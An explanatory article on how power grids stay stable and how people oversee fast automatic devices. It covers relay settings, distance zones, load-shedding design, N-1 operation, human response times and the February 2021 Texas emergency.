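# Human oversight of grid decisions too fast for people: protection settings, operating envelopes, review and AI control

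## How does a power grid stay stable, and who acts when something breaks?

An electric power grid is a network of generators, high-voltage transmission lines and substations that carries electricity from power stations to homes and businesses. Running one requires constant decisions about how much each generator produces, which lines stay in service and, in an emergency, which customers lose supply. People make most of these decisions over minutes, hours or years. Automatic devices make the ones needed within milliseconds or seconds, before a control-room operator (the person on shift who watches the grid and gives orders) could notice that anything had happened. People oversee these devices mainly beforehand, when engineers choose the conditions under which a device will act, and afterwards, when investigators examine what it did. Nearly all of this automation is conventional, meaning it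 follows rules and thresholds that people wrote. How far the same oversight could govern artificial intelligence acting at that speed depends first on how a grid works and what the existing devices do.

### Frequency, voltage and synchronism

Large grids run on alternating current, which completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Conventional power stations produce it with spinning generators, and its frequency follows their speed. Grids store little electricity, although battery capacity is growing, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. When generation exceeds demand, the frequency rises. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), compares frequency to the water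 level in a tank with one pipe filling it and another draining it. The whole grid shares one frequency, so the sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky lowers it from Miami to Toronto.

Inertia, the tendency of heavy rotors to keep turning, is the first thing to slow such a fall. Governors, devices that measure each generator's speed, then admit more steam or water to the turbine when it slows. They respond in a fraction of a second, before control-room operators can act. A large frequency deviation can damage turbine blades by making them vibrate, so if the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. Engineers call this automatic load shedding. Solar plants, batteries and modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that do not add inertia as a heavy rotor does. FERC warns that a single fault can also disconnect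 many inverter-based plants at once, which makes frequency harder to control.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line or a motor, varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power. Motors and transformers work through magnetic fields that build up and die away in every cycle, and reactive power is the energy that moves back and forth to sustain them. Real power does the useful work. The primer compares them to people moving a heavy ball across a slope. Two people, representing real power, push the ball forward. A third, representing reactive power, doesn't push it forward but is needed to keep it from rolling downhill.

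A shortage of reactive power lowers the voltage and, in the worst case, causes a collapse that nobody can stop. A surplus raises the voltage until it breaks through insulation and causes electric arcs. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and heavily loaded lines consume it, so high voltage can be a problem when demand is low. Because reactive power is hard to send over long distances, generators and other equipment near the problem have to supply or absorb it. An expert panel's report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists gaps in voltage and reactive power control among the causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

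The remaining condition is synchronism. All the conventional generators on one grid turn in step, almost as if a single shaft joined them. The rotors at the sending end of a line run slightly ahead of those at the receiving end, and this angle determines how much power flows. For a simple line the relation is

P = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ

where P is the power, V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is the angle between the two ends. Power increases with the angle up to 90 degrees. Beyond that, a wider angle carries less power, and a generator that swings too far past the peak speeds up and falls out of step. Even a modest loss of synchronism can damage generating equipment, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into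 an outage that hit an area of about 50 million people. In extreme cases the grid splits into electrical islands, each with its own frequency.

### How one disconnection leads to another

A fault is a short circuit, often caused by lightning, a tree or an animal giving current a path it should not have. Current in the line jumps and voltage drops. A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency. When a set condition is met, it signals a circuit breaker, a heavy switch, to disconnect the line. That condition is the relay's setting, a threshold, time delay or logic rule that somebody chose in advance. Relays can disconnect a faulted line in less than a tenth of a second. Most faults are temporary, so many lines reconnect automatically after a short pause and stay in service if the fault has gone. Backup relays wait a little longer and act if the first relay or its breaker fails, but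 they disconnect a larger part of the grid.

Suppose two identical lines, A and B, are the only link between a power station and a city. Each can carry 600 megawatts (MW) without overheating, and together they carry 800 MW, so each carries 400. No one sets that division, because alternating current spreads over every available path in inverse proportion to the path's impedance (resistance and reactance combined), and devices to control the flow are too expensive for general use, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explains. If A had half the impedance of B, it would carry two thirds of the power.

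Lightning now strikes line A, and the line's relay correctly disconnects it. Line B immediately carries all 800 MW, a third more than its limit. The wire heats, stretches and sags, and after some minutes it may touch a tree and cause a second fault. In 2003 one overloaded line in Ohio carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped.

Other effects are quicker. The reactive power that a line absorbs grows with the square of the current, so B alone absorbs about twice as much as A and B did together, and the city's voltage drops. The generators must also shift to a new angle. If each line could transfer at most 1,000 MW under the formula above, the angle widens from about 24 degrees to about 53, and the rotors overshoot before settling, like a weight bouncing on a spring. If the two lines had been carrying more than 1,000 MW in total, B alone could not have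 carried that power at any angle.

Protective relays can then disconnect line B before it sags. A common type of relay divides voltage by current to estimate the line's impedance, because a fault makes that ratio very small. An overload also lowers the ratio. If the voltage falls by a tenth while the current doubles, the ratio drops to 45 percent of its earlier value. The Task Force found that when several outages coincide, these relays cannot distinguish the resulting high currents and low voltages from a real fault. A relay may therefore disconnect a line that has no fault, even though the relay is working as set.

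With both lines disconnected, the city is short of 800 MW and the power station has 800 MW too much. A real grid would usually have other routes, and the power would shift onto them, bringing each closer to its limit. A cascade is a chain of disconnections in which each makes the next more likely. In the Task Force's view, human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

### The N-1 rule

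The main defence is to run the grid so that the first loss does no further harm. Under the N-1 criterion (N elements, minus one), the grid must always be able to lose its most important generator, line or other single element without pushing the rest past their emergency limits. In the example, the grid operator, which runs the transmission network and keeps it in balance, would hold the total flow to 600 MW. Each line would then carry 300 MW, half its capacity. If line B had an emergency rating of 700 MW for two hours, the operator could allow a total of 700 MW and, if the other line failed, would have two hours to bring the flow down. Voltage and synchronism also limit the flow, and the lowest limit applies.

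After a loss, the operator has to prepare for the next one. In the United States, FERC gives 30 minutes as the longest acceptable time to return the grid to a state that could withstand another single loss. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) also governs how grid operators run their networks. Under the network code wording in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, operators are to begin remedial action and recover compliance "as soon as reasonably practicable". Some areas also guard against two simultaneous losses, for instance where one lightning strike could take out two lines that hang from the same towers. The Task Force wrote in 2004 that a few areas did this, while according to FERC's primer most areas do.

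N-1 thus gives control room operators minutes to deal with a problem that they would otherwise have to solve in seconds. It protects the grid least between the first loss and the end of the readjustment, because a second loss then may leave the grid in a condition that no one has prepared for, with only automatic devices quick enough to respond.

### Who does what

| Party | Before a disturbance | During and after it |
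|---|---|---|
| Equipment owner, such as a utility or generating company | Installs and maintains lines, generators and relays, and applies the settings | Repairs equipment and supplies records |
| Protection engineer, working for an owner or grid operator | Calculates and tests relay settings | Reads the relay's records and judges whether it acted correctly |
| Grid operator | Studies possible losses, limits power flows and arranges reserves | Rebalances the grid and restores N-1 security |
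| Control-room operator | Keeps flows and voltages within the limits | Orders generators up or down, switches lines and, if necessary, cuts off customers |
| Regulator | Approves and enforces technical standards | Investigates, penalises breaches and seeks changes to the standards |

In the United States, several organisations share the grid operator's job. Transmission operators run the lines, balancing authorities match generation to demand, and reliability coordinators monitor a wide region and typically have the highest authority. FERC counts about 174 transmission operators and 101 balancing authorities. In Europe, a transmission system operator usually both runs the lines and matches generation to demand for a country or part of one, and regional coordination centres support it. National regulators and ACER, the EU agency for cooperation among energy regulators, oversee the system.

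Regulators oversee individual relays only indirectly. Congress gave FERC authority over grid reliability in 2005, after the 2003 blackout, but did not let it write the standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body with an independent board, develops them. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem. Regional entities carry out audits and investigate disturbances, under FERC review. These standards place bounds on the settings that owners may use. Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2026), a bulletin from the regional entity for Texas, announced in August that a revised standard on protection settings, PRC-024-4, would replace the existing one on 1 October 2026. The owner's engineers choose the settings within such bounds, using a good deal of calculation and some judgement.

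### Three kinds of automation

Protection disconnects equipment. A line relay isolates a short circuit, and a generator relay takes its generator off the grid before abnormal voltage or frequency damages it. Each relay works mainly from measurements at its own location and takes no action most of the time.

Continuous control adjusts equipment while keeping it connected. Governors do this, as do automatic voltage regulators, which raise or lower a generator's reactive output to hold the voltage at a scheduled level. Automatic generation control also works this way, using a central computer to send power stations small corrections that bring the frequency back to normal. People supervise these controllers by choosing their targets and limits.

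Emergency schemes protect the grid as a whole by disconnecting part of it. They include automatic load shedding and remedial action schemes, which take a planned action when a specified event occurs. With a remedial action scheme, the grid operator in the two-line example could keep sending 800 MW. If line A were lost, the scheme would automatically trip a 200 MW generator at the power station, leaving line B with 600 MW, and reserve plants near the city would supply the other 200 MW. The lines can then carry more power in normal operation, but safety depends on the scheme working. A control-room operator may have to switch it on beforehand, which is called arming.

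These functions can conflict. A relay that disconnects a generator at low frequency protects the machine but worsens the power shortage that lowered the frequency. Load shedding therefore has to happen first. Whether it does depends on the settings for both load shedding and generator disconnection, which different companies may have chosen.

None of these devices needs machine learning. Many modern relays are small computers, but they apply fixed logic to settings that an engineer has entered. An engineer can look up the frequency at which a load-shedding relay will act and how long it will wait. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation rather than from written rules. Training adjusts a large number of internal parameters, which together determine how the controller responds to each new measurement. There may be no equivalent setting to look up, in which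 case the engineer has to infer the controller's behaviour from tests or mathematical analysis, or limit its actions by other means.

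## Which grid decisions come too fast for a person?

A grid decision has to be automatic when harm would come before a person could prevent it. Engineers check this by comparing two times. The first is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. The second is the human decision cycle, the time a person or team needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide, act and see the effect.

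### How long people take

A person waiting for one expected signal can press a button in about a second. Control-room operators usually have a harder task, because a disturbance can set off many alarms at once and they have to work out what caused them before choosing a response. Nuclear engineers have estimated how long these steps take, because they must decide which safety actions a reactor crew can take and which must be automated.

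*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes the response times in a US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, which are based on simulator measurements from 1984. For an event that engineers expect at least once in ten years of a reactor's operation, the standard allows seven minutes from the alarm, with five for diagnosis and two for a response that needs a single manipulation, such as closing a valve. The total rises to 14 minutes for an event likely once in ten to a hundred years, and to 26 minutes for a rarer accident, including 20 for diagnosis. Each further manipulation adds a minute.

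Crews therefore spend most of the time understanding the problem, and a quicker switch would save little. Rare events, where human judgement might seem most valuable, get the longest allowance. The figures are estimates at the 95 percent probability level, so they should cover nearly all crews and overstate the time a typical crew needs. They also cover only the time until the crew completes the action. On a grid, the effect may come later, since a power station can need several minutes to raise its output. Grid control rooms use different equipment and procedures, so the reactor figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that responding to an unfamiliar problem takes minutes rather than seconds.

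### Fixed waiting times in reactor design

Nuclear rules set a minimum time before a reactor's design can rely on operators to act, because designers cannot wait for a real accident to learn how fast a crew will be. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an earlier edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, used such times to determine whether operators could start or adjust a safety system or whether automatic protection had to do it. The safety analysis assumes that the crew does nothing until the minimum time has passed. If the result is unacceptable, the engineers cannot rely on the crew for that action. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes these criteria as simple rules for preliminary design, with conservative margins.

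German practice sets a single period of 30 minutes during which automatic systems must control an accident without help from the crew. According to Lee and colleagues, Korean engineers make the same assumption when they analyze accidents other than a major loss of coolant, however common or rare the event is. The crew can still act sooner, but the designer may not rely on it.

These rules give very different times for the same accident, a break in the letdown line, which is a pipe that draws water out of the reactor's cooling circuit. Korean analyses assume that nobody responds for 30 minutes. The US regulator accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which the Korean plants were based. The standard would give seven or 14 minutes, depending on how often engineers expect the break. Lee and colleagues argue that 30 minutes is too cautious because it lengthens the calculated leak and makes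 the plant's safety margin look smaller than it is. They add that the Korean plants would first have to verify that the shorter times suit them. The argument for the longer period is that safety then depends less on a stressed crew making a correct diagnosis quickly.

Reliability is another reason to automate. In a 1982 evaluation recorded in NRC's *Item B-17*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that conventional automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators would fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later. The staff called the uncertainties in their analysis very large. The NRC eventually closed the matter without requiring more automation because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. It could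 leave actions to operators only when they had minutes to spare.

The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time each manual action needs. Grid operators could use the same method for their own emergency actions by timing crews in a simulator and comparing those times with how fast the grid could fail.

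### From milliseconds to hours

The British transmission standard comes close to defining which grid events are too fast for a person to handle. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), a study for the British energy regulator Ofgem, quotes the standard's definition of a "transient time-phase", typically the first five seconds after an event. This phase includes fault clearance, automatic switching and the fast responses of generator controls. The standard also defines a "major system fault", which includes a sequence of events so fast that the operator cannot practically make the grid secure again between them. A person may therefore have time to deal with either of two losses alone but not with both in quick succession.

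The table gives typical times. The high-voltage figures are for Spain and come from *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a presentation by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation.

| Decision | Typical time | Who or what can act |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulted line | Less than 0.1 second | Protective relay |
| Disconnecting a solar or wind plant because of high voltage | About 0.2 to 1 second | The plant's own protection |
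| Automatic load shedding | About 0.5 second after frequency crosses the threshold | Protective relay |
| Preventing loss of synchronism | About 1 to 5 seconds | Relays, automatic voltage regulators and remedial action schemes |
| Stopping a sudden fall in frequency | Seconds | Governors and fast batteries |
| Frequency regulation | Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control, with control-room operators able to step in at the slower end |
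| Manual load shedding | Minutes | Control-room operators, if they have the authority and a plan |
| Relieving an overheating line | About 20 minutes for a moderate overload | Control-room operators |
| Restoring N-1 security after a loss | Up to 30 minutes in the United States | Control-room operators |
| Day-ahead planning | Hours | Planning staff and control-room operators |

All the automatic devices in the table are conventional.

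The 20-minute limit for an overheating line comes from a short-term rating that Bell describes. A larger overload leaves less time. There is also less time if a relay responds to the overload as if it were a fault and disconnects the line.

Load shedding has two rows because either people or relays can do it. Control-room operators usually shed load by hand when frequency or voltage is falling slowly, and relays do it when the fall is fast, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). The action is the same, so the speed of the event determines whether it has to be automatic.

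A single disturbance can also start in the slow rows and end in the fast ones. The 2003 blackout began with problems in Ohio that developed over more than an hour, and it ended in a cascade. In Spain in April 2025, operators had to switch reactors (coils that lower the voltage) by hand, and the collapse came 27 seconds after the main generator losses began, according to EPRI's timeline.

### Calculating how fast frequency falls

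For a sudden loss of generation, engineers can estimate the time available with a short formula. The initial rate at which frequency falls depends on the energy stored in the spinning machines:

rate of fall = (lost power × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × stored rotating energy)

Engineers usually give the stored energy in gigawatt-seconds (GW·s). One gigawatt-second is the energy that a gigawatt of power delivers in a second. The 2 is there because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a rotor that loses 1 percent of its energy loses about half a percent of its speed.

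Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 200 GW·s of energy stored in its spinning machines loses 1.8 GW of generation. The machines lose 0.9 percent of that energy each second and slow by 0.45 percent, so frequency falls by 0.225 Hz per second. In Britain, the first of eight stages of automatic load shedding acts at 48.8 Hz. If nothing responded, frequency would fall the 1.2 Hz to that level in about 5.3 seconds. The reactor standard allows five minutes for diagnosing a fairly common event, which is more than 50 times as long.

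A small electrical island has much less time. If it is short of 0.9 GW and has only 3.5 GW·s of stored energy, frequency falls by about 6.4 Hz per second, or 1 Hz in under 0.2 seconds. Even relays may be too slow, because FERC and NERC give about half a second as the typical time for a load-shedding relay to act, and the island would lose more than 3 Hz in that time. Its operators would have to act beforehand, for example by limiting how much power the area imports over lines it might lose.

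The formula leaves out everything that slows the fall, including governors, batteries and motors that draw less power as they slow down. It also treats the grid as one machine. Bell points out that after a disturbance the measured frequency changes at different rates in different places, so load-shedding relays may act in one region and not in another. The formula therefore gives an estimate of the time available, and setting individual relays requires more detailed simulation.

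### Texas, February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator for most of the state, faced a frequency emergency that people had time to handle. In the severe cold of 14 and 15 February 2021, generators failed, mostly because equipment froze. The grid lost about 6,000 MW of generation in the three hours after 10 p.m. ERCOT first called on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand. When that was not enough, its control-room operators ordered the local transmission companies to cut customers off.

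| Time on 15 February | Frequency (Hz) | Total load ordered off (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:26 a.m. | 60.001 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:54 a.m. | 59.304 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:02 a.m. | Above 60 | 10,500 |

At 1:51 a.m. frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on many generators' protective relays. It stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was still running. FERC and NERC concluded that the whole ERCOT grid might then have lost power. Frequency also came within 0.004 Hz of 59.3 Hz, the first threshold for automatic load shedding, and relays cut about 276 MW of load because their measurements were close to that threshold.

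The operators had minutes because the losses came one at a time. Between 1:44 and 1:49 a.m., five generators with a combined output of 1,712 MW failed, and frequency fell from 59.817 to 59.504 Hz. The grid had between 254 and 349 GW·s of stored energy during the event. If all five generators had failed at the same instant and nothing had responded, frequency would have fallen to 59.3 Hz in roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, according to the formula, and only relays could have shed load in time.

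The relay settings gave people time as well. ERCOT's rules require a generator's underfrequency relay to wait at least nine minutes when frequency is between 58.4 and 59.4 Hz. The minimum is 30 seconds between 58.0 and 58.4 Hz, and two seconds between 57.5 and 58.0 Hz. At 57.5 Hz and below, the relay need not wait. Control room operators can act usefully within nine minutes if they already know what to do, but not within two seconds.

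ERCOT's operators knew what to do because others had settled much of it beforehand. Written procedures set a numerical threshold for each emergency level, such as the amount of reserve left. At 1:18 a.m. the reserve fell below 1,430 MW, the threshold for the highest level. Two minutes later ERCOT declared that level and ordered the first 1,000 MW of demand cut. The operators had the authority to order this, and the transmission companies had plans listing which circuits to disconnect and which to spare, including those supplying hospitals and police stations. Frequency was back at 60 Hz six minutes after the order, although more generator failures soon pulled it down again.

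Regular drills were supposed to be part of this preparation. NERC's standards require emergency training on simulators, and the Texas companies normally practise load shedding. Because of the pandemic, ERCOT did not hold its winter 2020 load-shedding drills, though it did hold a session on restarting the grid after a blackout, which included recovery from abnormal frequency. The response in February therefore depended more on earlier training and written procedures than on recent practice. A state law passed in June 2021 provided for at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter.

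The operators saved the grid, but more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, most of them from causes connected to the outages. The load the operators had ordered off reached 20,000 MW by that evening, far more than the plans were designed for, and load shedding continued for nearly three days. Companies struggled to rotate the cuts among customers, and some people went without power for as long as four days in freezing weather. The plans also failed to protect most of the gas production and processing sites the investigators surveyed, so some of the cuts reduced the fuel supply to power stations.

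Cutting so much load by hand also weakened the automatic defence. ERCOT reserves at least a quarter of its load for automatic shedding, but companies had to use some of those circuits for the manual cuts. Relays cannot shed load that is already disconnected, so an emergency that people can manage in minutes may leave less load to shed automatically if frequency then drops suddenly.

### Why the boundary moves

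Forecasts and live measurements of reserves, line flows and voltage can reveal a problem while a person still has time to deal with it. In Texas, ERCOT issued an advisory about low reserves at 11:32 p.m. on 14 February, nearly two hours before it cut off the first customers. Frequency at the time of the advisory was 59.963 Hz, within the normal range, so an operator watching only frequency would have seen no emergency. To help operators see problems early, Bell recommends that Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) should have reliable real-time figures for the power flow at every point where the transmission network supplies a local one.

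Warning helps less with a sudden failure, where the amount of stored energy matters more. Britain has been lowering its minimum stored energy as wind, solar and batteries replace conventional power stations. The minimum went from 140 to 120 GW·s under a policy recommended in 2023, and Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved a further cut to 102. By the formula, if nothing responded, losing 1.8 GW would bring frequency down to 48.8 Hz in about 3.7 seconds at 140 GW·s, 3.2 at 120 and 2.7 at 102. No person could act in time at any of these levels, so the reduction mainly affects how fast the automatic response has to be.

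NESO plans to make up for the lost inertia partly by adding 200 MW of a fast service that batteries provide. Under current rules, frequency must return to 49.5 Hz within a minute. NESO calculates that the extra batteries would reduce the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23, and that the lower minimum for inertia could save up to £96 million a year. Bell agrees that any store of energy will do if it is large enough and can respond quickly enough. But a battery's controller has to measure the frequency and respond correctly, whereas a heavy rotor releases its energy without measuring anything. Bell therefore asked for evidence that the battery service is reliable under a wide range of conditions, and recommended steps to ensure that controller software is reliable and that companies manage its updates properly.

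Some small generators have relays that disconnect them when frequency changes too quickly, because a rapid change can mean the local network has separated from the main grid. If the main grid's own frequency falls fast enough, these relays may disconnect generators it still needs.

Bell broadly agreed that Britain could operate with less inertia without unduly increasing risk, but found that NESO had not presented its evidence clearly enough. Ofgem refused approval in December 2025 and gave it in May 2026, after NESO supplied more evidence and a slower timetable. People took more than a year to decide how the grid should respond to an event that could be over in seconds. NESO will first go down to 110 GW·s and trial lower inertia for at least ten weeks, then check the results against set criteria before going to 102 GW·s.

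## How do people decide in advance what a protective device will do?

In the Texas emergency of February 2021, control-room operators had nine minutes to raise the frequency because generator owners had set their relays to wait that long. A setting is a human decision that a device carries out later, perhaps years later, when nobody has time to reconsider it. The engineer must judge in advance which measurements would indicate a fault and which only a heavily loaded grid, and choose what the device should do when the two look alike. Relays that protect lines, protect generators or shed load all follow written settings, not a learned model.

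### How a distance relay locates a fault

Many high-voltage lines have a distance relay, also called an impedance relay, at each end. This is the type of relay that divides voltage by current:

Z = V / I

The result is the apparent impedance, in ohms. Every mile of line adds impedance, so the figure rises with the distance between the relay and the short circuit. On a 345-kilovolt (kV) line with an impedance of 60 ohms, which would be roughly 100 miles long, a short circuit halfway along gives about 30 ohms.

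The relay also measures the angle θ by which the current lags behind the voltage. GE Vernova, a grid equipment manufacturer, describes how engineers use this angle to split the impedance into resistance (R = Z cos θ) and reactance (X = Z sin θ) and plot the two as a point on a chart. A fault on a high-voltage line gives a large angle, often around 85 degrees, because the line's impedance is nearly all reactance. Customer demand gives a much smaller angle because most of it is real power.

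Engineers divide the area a relay covers into zones. Slides from SEL (2016), a relay manufacturer, give the zones' typical reaches as percentages of the line's impedance. A relay manual, ManualsLib's *Grouped Protection Elements*, gives the zone 2 delay.

| Zone | Typical reach | Reach for the 60-ohm line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 to 90 percent of the line | 48 to 54 ohms | None |
| 2 | 120 to 150 percent | 72 to 90 ohms | 0.2 to 0.6 second |
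| 3 | 200 percent or more | 120 ohms or more | Longer than zone 2 on the next line |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. *Security criterion for distance zone 1 applications in high SIR systems* lists several sources of error, including the line impedance value that engineers have on file and the transformers that scale down voltage and current for the relay. Engineers allow for lasting errors by shortening zone 1 further.

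Zone 2 covers the last part of the line and some of the next one. Its delay gives the next line's relay time to clear a fault there first. If the next line is short, the zone 2 areas of the two relays may overlap, and the engineer may have to choose a different delay.

Zone 3 backs up equipment at the next substation. Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, engineers at two utilities and a relay manufacturer, list the failures that protection engineers have to plan for, including those of relays, circuit breakers and the station battery. If the next substation's battery fails, all the breakers there may stay closed, and relays further away have to clear the fault.

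### Why a heavy load can look like a distant fault

Each conductor of a 345 kV line is at about 199 kV relative to the ground. At its full rating of 2,000 amperes (A), the line has an apparent impedance of about 100 ohms. In an emergency, the voltage might fall to 85 percent of normal while the current rises to 3,000 A, which would lower the apparent impedance to about 56 ohms. Both are below the 120 ohms that zone 3 needs to cover a second line of the same length.

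The angle gives the relay some protection against this mistake. A common type of relay trips when the measured point falls inside a circle on the chart. Its reach is longest at the line's own angle, here 85 degrees, and shorter at other angles:

reach at angle θ = longest reach × cos(85° − θ)

At 30 degrees, a reach of 120 ohms shrinks to about 69 ohms. The normal load of 100 ohms is outside the circle, so the relay does nothing. The emergency load of 56 ohms is inside it, and if it stays there until the zone 3 delay ends, the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. With the voltage at 85 percent, the relay would do this at any current above about 2,460 A, which is 23 percent over the line's rating. Control-room operators often have many minutes to relieve an overload of that size, but the relay would act within seconds.

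North American rules limit the reach of relays for this reason. The standard on relay loadability, PRC-023-6, gives owners a choice of criteria. Under the basic one, a relay must not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating for a loading period of about four hours. The engineer must check this with the voltage at 0.85 of normal and an angle of 30 degrees. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings V1.1* (2024), the guidance for the standard, gives the formula:

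Z = (0.85 × rated voltage) ÷ (√3 × 1.5 × rated current)

For the example, this is 0.85 × 345,000 ÷ (1.732 × 1.5 × 2,000), or about 56 ohms. The relay's reach at 30 degrees must be shorter than that. With the circular shape, its reach at 85 degrees could then be at most about 98 ohms, or 164 percent of the line's impedance. The original setting of 120 ohms would therefore break the rule.

NERC adopted the basis of this test in February 2004, after the 2003 blackout. Under its guidance, relays should leave operators free to deal with a short overload deliberately. The 150 percent figure was meant to approximate what a line can carry for 15 minutes, plus a safety margin, but the original study did not record how much of it was margin. NERC later judged 15 percent to be an appropriate margin, which implies that a typical line can carry about 30 percent more than its four-hour rating for 15 minutes.

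An owner that has studied its line's 15-minute rating may use that rating instead and add 15 percent. If the example line could carry 2,400 A for 15 minutes, the limit at 30 degrees would be about 61 ohms, and the relay could reach slightly further. Other criteria cover cases such as lines with weak sources of fault current. The standard leaves some of the decision to the owner's engineers, who also have to make sure the relay still detects every fault it should.

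European protection engineers have to allow for the same problem. ENTSO-E's *Best protection practices for HV EHV AC transmission system* covers it as "load encroachment" in its chapter on setting distance relays.

### Dependability and security

A relay is dependable if it always acts when needed and secure if it acts only when needed. A failure of either kind is a misoperation. Changing a single setting, such as the reach of zone 3, can improve one quality and worsen the other.

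Suppose the next line also has an impedance of 60 ohms. With a reach of 120 ohms, the relay can detect a fault anywhere along that line. This makes it more dependable but less secure, because an overload of 23 percent at low voltage could make it trip. Shortening the reach to 98 ohms lets the line carry up to 3,000 A under the test conditions, but the relay then covers only the first 64 percent of the next line.

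In practice the setting may cover less. Other lines often feed current into a fault from the substation where the two lines meet, which makes the relay measure the fault as further away than it is. If those lines supply as much current as the protected line does, the relay measures each ohm of the next line as two. The 98-ohm setting would then cover only about a third of the next line.

Engineers can avoid some of this conflict by changing the shape of the zone. The relay manual suggests a narrower, lens-shaped zone, a four-sided one, or a separate rule that stops the relay from tripping when the measurements look like load. With these changes, however, the relay may mistake a fault for load, because a fault through a tree or an electric arc can have enough resistance to give a similarly small angle. Engineers can also install a second relay and a second battery at the next substation, which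 costs more but reduces the need for zone 3.

The state of the grid also affects which error is worse. When every line is in service, dependability matters more, because the N-1 rule means that the grid can survive one needless disconnection, while an uncleared fault can damage equipment and make nearby generators lose synchronism. After several lines have failed, security becomes more important because another needless disconnection could start a cascade. An ordinary relay has the same settings in both conditions, so the engineer must choose settings that are acceptable in both.

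Using several relays can improve both qualities. Suppose each relay misses 1 percent of faults and trips wrongly in 1 percent of the cases where it should do nothing. If either of two relays can open the breaker, they miss only 0.01 percent of faults but trip wrongly about 2 percent of the time. If both have to agree, they miss about 2 percent of faults but trip wrongly only 0.01 percent of the time. With three relays and a rule that two must agree, both kinds of error fall to about 0.03 percent. These figures assume that the relays fail independently. If an engineer has entered the same wrong setting in all three, they will all make the same mistake, and requiring two to agree won't prevent it.

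### How engineers design automatic load shedding

An automatic load-shedding plan divides customers into blocks and sets the frequency at which relays disconnect each block. The designer chooses these frequencies, the size of each block and how long the relays wait before disconnecting it.

The first threshold must be low enough that losing a single large generator doesn't normally trigger it. The last must leave enough time for the frequency to recover before generators disconnect to protect themselves. NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings for Synchronous Generators* (PRC-024-4) sets the minimum time that a conventional generator's frequency protection must let it stay connected, unless the owner has documented an equipment limit. On the grid that covers most of eastern North America, the minimum is about 33 seconds at 58.5 hertz (Hz) and about 4 seconds at 58 Hz, and there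 is no minimum at 57.8 Hz or below.

For example, an area with 10,000 MW of demand might have relays that disconnect a 500 MW block at each of 59.3, 59.1, 58.9, 58.7 and 58.5 Hz. If the area suddenly lacks 1,200 MW, disconnecting the first two blocks leaves it 200 MW short. Governors may make up the difference. If they don't, disconnecting a third block leaves the area with 300 MW too much generation, and the frequency rises until the governors reduce output. Larger blocks stop a fall in frequency sooner but can exceed the shortage by more. Smaller blocks match the shortage more closely but require more stages, and the later stages act at lower frequencies.

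The delay guards against false measurements. A relay needs several cycles of voltage to calculate the frequency, and a short circuit can briefly distort the result. NPCC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2012), a standard for northeastern North America, set a minimum delay of 0.1 second on the eastern grid and 0.2 second in Québec.

If the frequency is falling at 0.5 Hz per second, it drops a further 0.1 Hz during a 0.2-second delay between the threshold and the disconnection. The first block in the example would therefore disconnect at 59.2 Hz, before the frequency reached the second threshold, so the remaining relays could respond to a grid that had already lost some of its load.

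At 6 Hz per second, the frequency drops by 1.2 Hz in the same 0.2 second, to 58.1 Hz. It passes all five thresholds in the first 0.13 second, before any block has disconnected. The five blocks, which were designed to disconnect in stages, then disconnect almost together, cutting 2,500 MW whether or not the area needs to lose that much.

The North American standard for these plans is NERC's PRC-006-5, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*. It requires planning coordinators, the organizations that study the future needs of an area's grid, to design the plans. Each coordinator must first identify parts of the grid that could separate into islands, then simulate shortages of up to 25 percent of demand in each island. The plan must keep the frequency within set limits for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

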